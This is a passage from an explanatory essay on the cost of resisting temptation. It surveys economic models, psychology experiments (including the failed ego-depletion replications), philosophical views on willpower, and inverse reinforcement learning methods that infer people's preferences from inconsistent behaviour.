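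In five studies of single food choices, Becker, Jostmann and colleagues (2019, *Spoiling the Pleasure of Success*) found that the more conflict people felt while choosing, the worse they felt about what they had chosen, even when it was healthy. Of the measures of feeling, this is the closest to what Gul and Pesendorfer describe, because a person who picks the apple enjoys it less if the choice was a struggle. The evidence isn't conclusive, since someone who doesn't much like apples will probably feel more conflict about taking one and also be less pleased with it.

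In the same studies, Becker and colleagues found that conflict also made people feel worse about unhealthy choices. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't predict this, because in it someone who takes the most tempting thing on the menu incurs no self-control cost. Guilt could explain the result, as in the models of Noor and Ren and of Kopylov. Or being torn may be unpleasant whatever a person chooses. If so, a person with a beta of 0.4 who eats the brownie after a long hesitation loses something that the present-bias model also leaves out.

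### Working after resisting

Toussaert found only marginal evidence that people with access to the secret story did their job less well. She measured performance while the temptation was present, whereas Bucciol, Houser and Piovesan's *Temptation at Work* (2013) measured it afterwards. Some participants had to resist joining others who were watching a funny video for 10 minutes. They were then less productive on a later task than people who hadn't had to resist anything. This drop in performance has more than one possible cause, since they may have been annoyed at being left out, or still curious about the video, when they started work.

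In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for the idea that self-control uses up a limited resource, so people who have just exerted it do worse at the next task that requires it. Researchers usually test this by giving half the participants a task that requires self-control and the other half an easier version, then giving everyone the same second task.

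Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their meta-analysis of published studies estimated that exerting self-control worsened performance on a second task by 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average person who had exerted self-control would do worse than about 73 per cent of those who had not. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Carter and colleagues corrected for this bias, the estimate fell to nearly zero.

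Hagger then led a preregistered replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Participants saw words one at a time and pressed a key for those containing the letter "e", following either easy or difficult rules, then did a reaction-time task. The effect was about 0.04 standard deviations, which Drummond and Philipp (2017), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, describe as trivial and not significantly different from zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failure to find the effect, in the large Many Labs 3 project. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published a second preregistered test across many laboratories and found an effect of 0.06, which was also not significant.

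Defenders of ego depletion argue that the replications didn't tire anyone. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that in Baumeister's original version of the letter task, people first formed a habit of crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to override it, whereas in the replication they never formed the habit. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the later test doesn't settle the question either. These objections could save the theory, but if the effect requires such a particular task, it can hardly explain everyday lapses such as giving in to a brownie after a morning of emails.

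In *Temptation in the background*, a study of children, boys who had been near tempting food without eating it showed better self-control afterwards, perhaps because they were still using whatever had helped them the first time. Girls didn't show the effect. A result in only one subgroup is weak evidence, but it is another reason to doubt that resisting temptation always weakens later self-control.

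The failed replications weaken Fudenberg and Levine's 2012 model more than Gul and Pesendorfer's. Fudenberg and Levine assume that self-control depletes a stock of willpower, and psychologists' work on depletion was part of the case for their model. Gul and Pesendorfer assume only that resisting temptation is costly at the time. The replications had people look for letters, which isn't a temptation, and a person can find it unpleasant to sit beside a brownie for an hour and still work well afterwards.

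In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) combined the results of many brain-imaging studies and found an anatomical link between self-control and the way the brain registers the cost of mental effort. From this they predicted that people who go out of their way to avoid mental effort will also have poor self-control. They call their results the first independent evidence that self-control has a cost. The link makes the idea more plausible but doesn't show how large the cost is.

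### What hungry dieters will pay

The cost of resisting temptation can be measured by how much people will pay to avoid the temptation. Raio and Glimcher (2021), in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*, tested Gul and Pesendorfer's idea that resisting is costly by giving hungry dieters $10 and asking how much of it they would pay to spend half an hour beside a much less tempting food instead of one they found very tempting. The dieters bid once before the food arrived and then every few minutes while it was in front of them. Each bid had a 2 per cent chance of counting, and the auction was designed so that people did best by bidding what the swap was worth to them. After the last bid, the dieters spent another half-hour with the food, and the researchers noted who ate it.

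Some dieters would lose a $15 bonus if they ate the food, and others first held a forearm in ice water for three minutes, a standard way to cause stress.

| Condition | People | Average bid | Ate the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 32 | $1.57 | 22% |
| $15 penalty for eating | 34 | $2.85 | None |
| Ice water | 31 | $3.38 | 23% |
| Ice water and penalty | 31 | $2.74 | None |

Raio and Glimcher treat the bids as the cost of self-control, but a dieter who is afraid of lapsing will also pay to have the food removed. If the first group correctly foresaw a 22 per cent chance of eating it and were paying only to avoid that, they must have valued avoiding each lapse at about $7. That is a lot for one snack, though perhaps not for someone who cares about their diet. People who went on to eat the food had bid more than people who didn't, which we would expect whether the bids reflected fear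 of lapsing or the strain of resisting.

The penalty raised the average bid by $1.28, which suggests that people were bidding at least partly out of fear of giving in. If the cost of self-control is linear, a later penalty, like the delayed fine on the brownie, adds no strain for someone who wasn't going to eat the food anyway. Only people who would otherwise have given in have a reason to bid more, and if they were 22 per cent of the group, each would have had to add almost $6 to raise the average that much. Fear explains the rise more easily, because someone who believes they have a one in twelve chance of eating the food should pay $1.25 to avoid the risk of losing $15. Nobody in that group ate it, so if fear was the reason, it was exaggerated, as it was for some of the people who overpaid to remove Ek and Samahita's videos.

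The ice water is better evidence of strain, because it doubled the bids without changing the share of people who ate the food. But it added nothing when Raio and Glimcher combined it with the penalty. They suggest this was because the ice water did not raise levels of the stress hormone cortisol in that group. It is also possible that people who have just been in pain will pay more to get rid of any annoyance.

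In a final experiment, 16 dieters bid in advance to avoid foods that tempted them to different degrees. On average, they offered $1.16 to avoid the least tempting food, $2.99 for the middle one and $4.96 for the most tempting. They also offered more the longer they would have to sit beside the food. Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts that bids will rise with temptation, but they would also rise if people were more afraid of lapsing with more tempting foods. Some part of every bid probably has nothing to do with temptation, since the dieters offered more than a dollar to avoid even a food that hardly tempted them.

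Bids stayed about the same over the half-hour. In the group with nothing added, they averaged $1.47 before the food arrived and $1.58 afterwards. The dieters seem to have known in advance how they would feel, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model requires, and there is no sign that resisting became harder, though some dieters may simply have repeated their earlier bids.

### Pride, regret and feeling like oneself

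Resisting can also feel good. In *Tempted or Not?*, Mukhopadhyay and Johar (2007) studied people who came across something they hadn't planned to buy. Those who bought it felt happy but a little guilty, and those who didn't felt proud. Andrade and Hoyle (2022), in *Succeeding and Failing at Self-Control*, describe a similar mix of feelings in the wider research, and add that people who felt more conflicted may be less proud of their success and less satisfied with it. In a 2018 review, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola note more generally that people usually avoid effort but often value something more because it took effort.

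Organisator's *Resist temptation?* summarises research by Michail Kokkoris and colleagues, which found that people who rely on their feelings to make decisions get less satisfaction from resisting temptation than people who decide mainly by reasoning. Those who relied on feelings felt that they were suppressing their needs and being less true to themselves, whereas those who relied on reasoning saw self-control as a way to be happy. Two people can therefore put the same effort into refusing a brownie and feel quite differently about it.

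People with high self-control may also be happier partly because they care about different things. Bernecker, Becker and Guobyte (2025), in *High Self-Control Individuals Prefer Meaning over Pleasure*, found that such people tend to prefer meaningful activities to pleasant ones. If so, they may refuse a brownie easily because it appeals to them much less than the alternative. Their happiness would then be weak evidence of what resisting costs someone who badly wants the brownie.

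People's feelings about resisting also depend on when researchers ask. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, people who thought about how they would feel soon afterwards tended to make the virtuous choice, while people who thought about regrets in the distant future tended to indulge. The feeling of having missed out often grows over time. A rating taken an hour after lunch could therefore show pride in a refusal that the person regrets ten years later.

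Pride also complicates the prices. Suppose refusing the brownie causes someone 3 units of strain but gives them 1 unit of pride. The menu with both desserts is worth 8 to them, compared with 10 for the apple alone, so they would pay 2 to have the brownie removed, a third less than the strain. If the pride were worth 4, the menu with both would be worth 11, and they would want the brownie kept available so that they could refuse it. About a fifth of Toussaert's participants gave a ranking of this kind, with the open menu first and the guaranteed story last. She didn't measure pride, and some of them may just have liked having a choice. But anyone who ranked the menus that way out of pride could have struggled to resist the story and still offered nothing to remove it.

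## Whether the strain of resisting is a loss or a valued exercise of agency

If refusing a brownie can make people proud, the strain of refusing it may not be a pure loss. Philosophers disagreed about this long before economists tried to measure the strain. Some saw the struggle as a sign that a person's desires need correcting, and others saw it as the use of an ability worth having. Economists have since added that resisting today gives people a reason to trust themselves tomorrow. Whether customers are better off when the canteen removes the brownie depends partly on which of these views is right.

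### Putting a value on resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer treat the strain as a cost like any other, and assume that an option people don't take can't make them better off. To see what changes if resisting is worth something in itself, we can add an amount *a* to their formula whenever a person turns down the most tempting option on the menu. In the running example, where the brownie has a v of 3, the menu with both desserts is now worth

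10 − 3 + *a*

As in the earlier example of pride, a person whose *a* is above 3 wants the brownie on the counter so they can refuse it. This preference violates Set Betweenness.

| Value of resisting (*a*) | Choice, brownie's v of 3 | Gain from removing it | Choice, brownie's v of 5 | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Apple | 3 | Brownie | 4 |
| 2 | Apple | 1 | Apple | 3 |
| 4 | Apple | −1 | Apple | 1 |

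The extra term changes what people eat as well as how they feel about it. Someone facing a brownie with a v of 5 eats it when *a* is 0 and resists when *a* is above 1. The term also changes the conclusion about the canteen of 100 people, where removing the brownie was better only because 30 of them lost 3 each by refusing it. If those 30 each valued resisting at more than about 1.7, the canteen should keep the brownie.

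A constant *a* oddly implies, though, that the ideal temptation is one that takes no effort to refuse, since the person still gets the full value of resisting. It seems more natural for a harder refusal to be worth more. Suppose resisting is always worth a third of the strain. Refusing the brownie then has a net cost of 2, and the person ranks every menu exactly like someone who gets no value from resisting but whose temptations are all a third weaker. We therefore could not tell from any ranking of menus that this person values resisting at all.

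If resisting were always worth more than the strain, people would seek out the worst temptations they could find, which hardly anyone does. More plausibly, people like a challenge within limits. If the value of resisting, *a*, is twice the square root of the strain, they do best with a temptation whose strain is 1, are indifferent to facing one whose strain is 4, and would pay to remove anything harder.

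In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012) argues that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the motivation needed to resist with the frustration, doubt or pain of resisting. In their formula, the temptation cost of refusing the brownie is 3 whether the apple is worth 9.5 or 100. Ainslie thinks that close choices are the exhausting ones and that people who are sure they won't lapse hardly struggle. He cites Orthodox Jewish smokers who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining takes little effort.

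Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that a smoker craves a cigarette less when smoking is out of the question, so v, the temptation utility, is lower on the Sabbath. Ainslie denies that confidence works by making the temptation less attractive, but a report of low effort fits either explanation. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, dispute Ainslie's view that keeping a resolution need not take effort.

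### Feeling no pull

Aristotle ranked the temperate person, whose desires already agree with their judgment, above the continent person, who has contrary desires and masters them. On this view, the strain of resisting is a symptom of desires that conflict with judgment. In the formula, the brownie has a v of 0 for the temperate person, who gets the full 10 even with the brownie in front of them.

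Removing the brownie also gives the continent person 10, but it leaves their desires as they were. If they eat one lunch in four at another canteen that still sells brownies, their average is 9.25. Aristotle would advise changing the desire as well as the menu. One way to do this is through habit. People who force themselves out of bed at six every morning to run often find that after a while they do it without thinking. But forming the habit involves strain at first, so an Aristotelian who wants to be rid of the strain might not want to remove every occasion for it.

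The finding that people with high self-control report fewer conflicts fits Aristotle's picture, although it doesn't show that they trained themselves out of wanting things. In *Virtues of Willpower*, Chislenko doubts that anyone is perfectly temperate, because even the most virtuous people Chislenko knows have to resist some desires, and even a saint would sometimes have to resist an urge to eat or sleep. If so, ranking temperance first does little to settle how to treat the strain felt by the people who actually eat at the canteen.

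### Strength as an achievement

Kant described virtue as the strength of a person's will to do its duty against opposing inclinations. Strength shows only against resistance, so on this view a struggle is nothing to be embarrassed about. The idea extends to ordinary resolutions, such as refusing a brownie, which is rarely a duty. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) sets out how that might work.

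Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Weak-willed people abandon it too readily when those desires arrive. Strong-willed people keep it when that is reasonable, and Holton argues that they do so with willpower, a separate ability to refuse to reconsider. A smoker who has resolved to quit can remind themselves of the resolution, but if they reconsider it with a cigarette in reach, they will probably decide to smoke.

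Holton argues that willpower is a separate ability because reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are tired, anxious or depressed, and these states weaken all of a person's resolutions at once. The states might instead strengthen every temptation at once, but he thinks a single ability is the simpler explanation. He also compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use and grows with training. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes a similar claim that resisting uses up the power it exercises. This part of his account depends on depletion research that large replications failed to confirm, but his observation that keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle does not.

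None of this shows that the struggle to resist is worth having. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after a day is desperate to drink. Persisting would show stubbornness rather than strength. He also describes psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which young children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. The children who waited best covered their eyes, sang or, in one case, took a nap. Holton isn't sure people would ordinarily say the napping child showed willpower, and he reserves the word for cases that take effort. Yet few people would think the child had done worse by sleeping through the temptation.

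Other philosophers are warier still of admiring strength for its own sake. *Strong-willed Akrasia* argues that strength of will is not simply a virtue, because people can be strong-willed in doing what they themselves judge to be wrong. Chislenko warns against "powering through" every obstacle. A sleepy surgeon with capable colleagues, for example, should usually hand over the operation. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Father Ferapont is proud of the willpower his fasting demonstrates, but Father Zosima, who enjoys his cherry jam, is the wise monk.

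Valuing an ability is also different from valuing occasions to use it. People admire firefighters' courage without hoping for more fires. Chislenko counts the disposition to use willpower as a virtue, alongside "volitional modesty", which is moderation in how much strain one takes on. Someone with both virtues would refuse the brownie if they had to, but would still be glad to eat at a canteen that had no brownies. Admiring willpower therefore doesn't imply that *a* is larger than 3, or even positive. A defender of the struggle could answer that willpower develops only with practice, but then the value of resisting lies in what it makes possible later.

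### Learning to trust oneself

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) model what resisting might make possible. In their model, present-biased people don't know how strong their willpower is. They find out only by facing a craving, and afterwards they can't accurately recall how strong the craving felt. They are more likely to remember whether they gave in, so they judge their willpower by their record.

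Suppose someone is on a two-day diet. Each morning they can skip it, which is worth 2, or start it. If they start, a craving comes in the afternoon. Holding out takes away 2 and brings 10 later, for a total of 8, while giving up halfway is worth 4. Strong-willed people always hold out. A weak-willed person has a beta of 0.3, so resisting the craving feels like a loss of 2/0.3, or about 6.7. That is more than the 6 they would lose by giving up, so they would give up if nothing else mattered.

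In the mornings, temptation makes skipping the diet, which is worth 2, feel worth 5. The person therefore starts only if they think there is at least a 25 per cent chance that they are strong-willed, since 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Suppose they put the chance at 40 per cent. If they give in on the first afternoon, they will conclude that they are weak-willed and won't start the next day, which loses them another 2. Giving in loses them 8 in total, so even a weak-willed person holds out on the first day.

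If a strict parent makes them hold out on the first day, they get the 8 but learn nothing about themselves, because anyone would have held out. The table shows average welfare over the two days by the long-run criterion.

| Initial belief that they are strong-willed | Left alone | Parent enforces the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 22% | 10.4 | 10 |
| 40% | 13.6 | 13.6 |

At 10 per cent confidence, a weak-willed person left alone would hold out only one time in three, so the parent's help is worth more than the lesson. At 22 per cent, holding out unaided could give the person just enough confidence to try again, and the parent's help removes that chance. At 40 per cent, the person is confident enough to start on the second day either way. Bénabou and Tirole find more generally that controls help people with little confidence in themselves, harm those with a moderate amount, and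 make no difference to those with a lot.

This is a weaker case for leaving the brownie on the counter than it seems, because the parent makes the person hold out but leaves the craving in place. A canteen that removed the brownie would also spare them the craving. The first day would then be worth 10 instead of 8, and removal would be ahead in every row. For practice at resisting to be worth more than relief from the craving in this example, the craving would have to lower the first day's value by less than half as much while still feeling just as strong to a weak-willed person at the time.

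The main experimental support comes from Kirby and Guastello (2001). They found pairs of payments for which each student preferred the smaller sum immediately to the larger one six days later, but preferred the larger one when both were further off. They then told the students that they would face the same choice again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and could choose differently each time. A third switched to waiting for the larger sum. When the experimenters suggested that the first choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the difference could be due to chance. Students seem to treat one choice as a sign of the next. The experiment doesn't show that resisting builds lasting confidence or that removing a temptation prevents that confidence from developing.

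Ainslie, whose earlier work inspired the model, explains the same behaviour without relying on forgetfulness. He uses the bet with oneself that Shefrin and Thaler borrowed from him, in which a person treats each choice as a test case for all similar ones. The bet works better if people's discounting is truly hyperbolic, because distant rewards then keep more of their value. In his example, rewards of equal size arrive every 10 periods. With a hyperbolic curve, a series of four is worth 2.15 times as much as the first alone, compared with 1.11 times for an exponential curve that values the first reward equally.

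Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment. If an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, refusing the next cigarette seems pointless. It seems just as pointless if the angel says that she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie concludes that refusing matters only as a precedent. This also counts against valuing resistance as an achievement, since someone who valued it for its own sake would have a reason to refuse in both cases.

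Holton questions whether a reasonable person could believe that so much depends on one cigarette. Many smokers quit only after several attempts, so a smoker who knows this has little reason to think one lapse ruins everything. Both versions of the self-trust theory may therefore rely on people taking their lapses more seriously than the evidence justifies.

### Separating pride from caution

The most direct sign that someone values resisting temptation more than they mind the strain would be a wish to keep a temptation available that they expect to refuse. About a fifth of the people in the story experiment ranked the menus that way, but they may have been unsure what they would want, so the ranking alone doesn't show that they valued resisting.

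An experimenter could separate the two motives by adding a third arrangement. Besides committing to the apple on Monday or choosing at the counter on Tuesday, people could order on Tuesday morning, when they know whether they need the brownie that day but have not yet seen it. Suppose one person places no value on resisting but needs the brownie on two days in five, when they have missed breakfast and it is worth 16 to them. Another never needs it and values resisting at 4. The brownie has a v of 3 for both.

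| Arrangement | Sometimes needs the brownie, *a* of 0 | Never needs it, *a* of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the apple on Monday | 10 | 10 |
| Order on Tuesday morning | 12.4 | 10 |
| Choose at the counter on Tuesday | 10.6 | 11 |

Both people would rather choose at the counter than commit on Monday, and that is all the usual rankings would show. Only the person who values resisting would rather choose at the counter than order in the morning. Someone who just wants to keep their options open can wait until the morning and order then, without the strain, provided that nothing they learn later would change their mind.

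The experiment would need some controls. People may like the smell of brownies, so some should face a display that isn't for sale. Others may want to be seen refusing, so the choice should be private. The experimenter could also make the offer on the last day before the canteen closes for good, to test whether people are building self-trust. Someone who values the achievement should still want the counter, but someone building self-trust has less reason to, unless they think the confidence will help them elsewhere. Nobody has published such an experiment.

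### Strain that people would keep

Two people sit at a table where others are eating and smoking. One is fasting for religious reasons and would turn down an offer to move the food. The other has recently quit smoking and would be delighted if everyone put their cigarettes away. Both feel a strain and resist, but only the first endorses the strain, in the sense that they would choose it in advance.

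People often value the strain of resisting in some activities but not others. Some researchers recommend making only one New Year's resolution, because people who make several are less likely to keep any of them, and Chislenko cites this advice as an example of volitional modesty. A person training for a marathon may value the effort of the last mile and still want the canteen to remove the brownie. Their *a* is high for running and close to zero for lunch, so an observer can't measure it once and treat it as a fixed trait.

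Asking people whether they would take a pill that permanently removed the temptation of brownies, and changed nothing else, would help show what the strain of resisting means to them. Those who see the strain as a loss or a symptom should take the pill. So should those who resist only to build self-trust, if brownies are their only worry, because they would no longer need that trust. Only people for whom the value of the struggle itself outweighs the strain should refuse.

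Even a person who seems to embrace the struggle may not endorse it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, strong-willed people sometimes resist when it does them more harm than good, because they fear seeing themselves as weak. The paper compares them to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. The model implies that strong-willed people, who resist more than anyone else, would welcome an arrangement made in advance that kept them from doing so.

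Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson (2002) that found something similar but milder. People chose in advance which prize they would get if they won a draw. About a quarter preferred a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash worth as much or more, and many of them explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible like rent. They could have bought the treat with the cash, but they didn't trust themselves to do so.

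## Algorithms that infer preferences from inconsistent behaviour

The people who chose a massage over cash could explain why, but a program given only their choices has to infer the reason. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. A programmer writes a model of how people's values produce their behaviour, and the program finds the values that best explain the observed behaviour. Most of these models assume that people do what is best for them apart from random mistakes, and that larger mistakes are rarer. In the usual version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value.

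Suppose the canteen's records show that someone takes the brownie three days in four. Under this model, the brownie must be worth about 1.1 more than the apple, because *e* to the power of 1.1 is about 3. Yet the random indulger in the running example has the same record and values the apple at 4 more than the brownie. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The estimate is wrong because the model treats lapses as random errors that could go either way, whereas temptation pushes people in one direction.

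### Two walks past a donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) includes lapses in self-control in its model of behaviour. Its simulated people walk around a grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. They discount hyperbolically, so a meal *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where a larger *k* means steeper discounting. Some are naive and others are sophisticated.

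In a simplified version, *k* is 1, a donut is worth 6 and a cafe meal is worth 14. One donut shop is 4 steps from the start, and the other is on the direct 8-step route to the cafe.

| Where the walker is | Nearest donut | Cafe by the direct route | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/5 = 1.2 | 14/9 = 1.56 | Cafe |
| One step from the donut shop on the route | 6/2 = 3 | 14/5 = 2.8 | Donut |

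Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe but ends up eating a donut. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same and takes a 10-step detour that avoids the donut shop. Reaching the cafe this way is worth 14/11, or 1.27, to her at the start, which is still more than the nearer donut is worth.

A program that sees Beth's detour can infer that the cafe is worth between 13.2 and 15 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she could have taken the direct route without giving in. Alice's walk is consistent with a wider range, from 10.8 to 15.

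In practice, Evans and colleagues' program has to infer how steeply the walker discounts, whether they are naive, how often they make mistakes and what they believe about the shops. It calculates how probable each of many combinations of these is, given the walks. Alice's walk might mean that she is naive or just very erratic. If the noodle shop turns out to be closed, a detour like Beth's might mean that the walker wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

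In one test, the researchers gave the program three trips by the same walker, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long way round. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and this rose when the researchers assumed from the start that very erratic behaviour was less likely. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts, and had to treat the trip to the cafe as a slip.

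Fifty people saw the same three walks, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is too close to half to show that most people would agree with the program, but it does show that many people don't assume someone prefers what they choose most often. In another test, 120 people first saw evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation of the walks. People without that evidence more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one of the donut shops.

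Agreement with onlookers is a limited test, because onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

### Behaviour that fits two sets of values

Even unlimited data may not be enough to infer a person's preferences. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask how much a program could learn about those preferences if it knew exactly how the person behaves and discounts the future.

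In their example, a person can join a gym or go home. Joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with *k* equal to 1. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

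| Type of person | How they plan | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keep to the plan that looked best at the start | Join and exercise |
| Naive | Follow whatever plan looks best now, and expect to keep to it | Join, then go home |
| Sophisticated | Choose what is best given what they will really do later | Go home without joining |

Skalse and Abate add random mistakes to each type's choices, then prove that in nearly every environment, behaviour leaves the person's values ambiguous. For any set of values, another set produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. This is true unless the exponential discounter gives the next step the same weight, relative to now, as the observed person does.

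The proof changes the person's values in a way that their discounting cancels out. It takes a situation that their actions can lead to, such as being a gym member, then adds 20 to the value of entering it and subtracts 40 from the value of every way of leaving it. The person in the example gives the next step half weight, so the two changes cancel when they decide whether to join. Once they have joined, every option is worse by 40, so their choice doesn't change either.

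| | Original values | Altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Joining and exercising, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Joining and going home, seen from the start | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising rather than going home, seen from the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, with no discounting | 13 | −7 |

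The person behaves identically in both columns, but by the long-run criterion they should join and exercise if they have the original values and never join if they have the altered ones. A program could not determine from the behaviour alone which advice is right. The same method works for the beta-delta formula, except that with a beta of 0.4 and a delta of 1, the program would subtract 50 instead of 40.

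The altered values are strange, since few people would love signing up and then find going home almost as painful as exercising. Anyone who knows about gyms would rule them out. So the theorem doesn't make the problem hopeless, but any solution must depend partly on the programmer's assumptions.

Changing the situation can also help. If the first session came two steps after joining instead of one, the person would give it a third of its full weight, and the added 20 would no longer cancel out. At the start, joining and exercising would be worth about 1.2 with the original values and 7.8 with the altered ones. Earlier work that assumed exponential discounting found that, under suitable conditions, seeing the same person in two different environments is enough to identify their values, according to *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu,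 2024).

Cao and colleagues also find conditions under which a program advising an investor could learn both the investor's values and a general pattern of discounting from investment decisions alone. Their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, because they assume the investor cares only about spending and final wealth, which rules out arbitrary rewards or penalties for entering and leaving situations. They also assume the investor weights each date by its place on the calendar rather than its distance from the present, and so never abandons a plan, which makes the result less useful for people who lapse.

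### A detour to avoid the strain

Evans and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, attach value to what people do and what they get. In their models, if Beth isn't mistaken about the shops and doesn't enjoy long walks, the only explanation for her detour is that she is afraid of giving in.

Carol takes the same detour to avoid having to resist the donut. The cafe has a u of 10 and a v of 0 for her, and the donut has a u of 6 and a v of 3. On the direct route she would still go to the cafe, but resisting the donut would take off 3 and leave her with 7. The extra walking on the detour takes off only 1, so she ends with 9. A program that models only naive and sophisticated walkers would classify her with Beth. If roadworks closed the detour, it would predict that she goes to the nearer donut shop, but she would walk straight to the cafe. A delayed fine for eating donuts would help Beth but, like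 the fine on the brownie, would not help Carol.

The programmer could try to fix the model by giving the pavement outside the donut shop a negative value, but the program would then predict that Carol avoids that pavement even when the shop is shut. Avoiding this error would require a separate value for each choice from each set of available options, or menu. Ten desserts make 1,023 possible menus and 5,120 combinations of a menu and a choice from it. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula calculates all 5,120 values from 20 numbers, a u and a v for each dessert.

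The program cannot learn those 20 numbers from choices at the counter, however many it sees, because the choices depend only on the sum u + v for each dessert. The formula also subtracts the largest v on the menu, but it subtracts the same amount from every dessert, so the choice stays the same, just as subtracting 40 from every option changed nothing in the gym example. Here, though, the subtracted number is part of the strain.

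The program needs data on choices between menus to split the sum. Suppose the person in the running example, whose brownie has a v of 3, makes the usual kind of random slips on both days.

| Choice the program sees | What the gap in value measures | Gap | How often the person picks the apple or the apple-only canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or brownie, at the counter on Tuesday | u + v | 10 − 9 = 1 | 73% |
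| Apple or brownie, ordered on Monday | u | 10 − 6 = 4 | 98% |
| Canteen with only apples or canteen with both, chosen on Monday | Gain from removing the brownie | 10 − 7 = 3 | 95% |

The apple's lead shrinks from 4 on Monday to 1 on Tuesday, so the brownie's v must be 3 higher than the apple's. This subtraction is valid only if people's choices are equally erratic on both days. If Tuesday's choices were twice as erratic, the person would take the apple 62 per cent of the time, and the program would estimate the difference in v as 3.5 instead of 3. The choice between canteens avoids this problem because the person also makes it on Monday.

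It is also the only one of the three that separates strain from present bias. For someone with a beta of 0.7, the apple's lead is smaller on Tuesday (1.6) than on Monday (2.8), but if they never slip, they don't care whether the canteen sells brownies. But Dekel and Lipman's result implies that the program would also have to count Tuesday's lapses to tell strain from random indulgence.

### A learner that includes the cost

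Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, built a program that allows for a self-control cost. His simulated person has an impulsive system, which values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and a reflective system, which values them at −1 and 1. The reflective system chooses, but its choice carries a cost proportional to the value the impulsive system loses. If the cost is 5 per unit, then when both foods are available the smoothie is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and the donut −1, so the person eats the donut.

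The impulsive system discounts much more steeply, keeping only 60 per cent of a reward's value for each step of delay, compared with 99 per cent for the reflective one. The donut therefore barely tempts the person from far away, and they head for the smoothie. Like Monday's orders in the canteen, choices made at a distance mostly reveal the reflective system's preferences, while choices made nearby reveal the combined influence of both systems.

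Peysakhovich simulated two versions of this person. In one, the impulsive system knows that the reflective system will refuse the donut later, and the person walks past one step away from it. In the other, the impulsive system always expects to get the donut, so each step away from it takes effort, which falls by 40 per cent with every extra step of distance. Like Carol, this person takes a longer route, partly to avoid the strain.

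He then generated 50 walks from every starting point on the grid and gave them to several programs. The ordinary one, which assumed a rational person, inferred that both people liked donuts, because they ate one whenever they started close to it. It would have recommended the donut to a designer choosing between offering a donut and offering nothing. The programs with the right version of the model learnt that only the impulsive system liked donuts. Of the programs with the wrong version, the one that assumed a wide berth drew the wrong conclusion from the walks of the person who passed close by, while the one that made the opposite mistake still put the preferences in the right order.

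This shows that a program can learn a cost of resisting from behaviour in a simple world where the cost exists. Peysakhovich gave his programs the true discount rates of both systems, which nobody could do for a real person, and if those rates were wrong, the program would split the donut's appeal wrongly. Fitting the model was also slow, and methods that improved an estimate step by step got stuck on bad answers. He didn't test it on people and says it is an open question which version describes them better.

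No new program with a self-control cost seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but recent work has relaxed other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, and proves when a program can and can't infer what they want from their early mistakes. Learning is a rival explanation for some apparent lapses in self-control, since a new gym member who stops going may have learnt that they dislike exercise.

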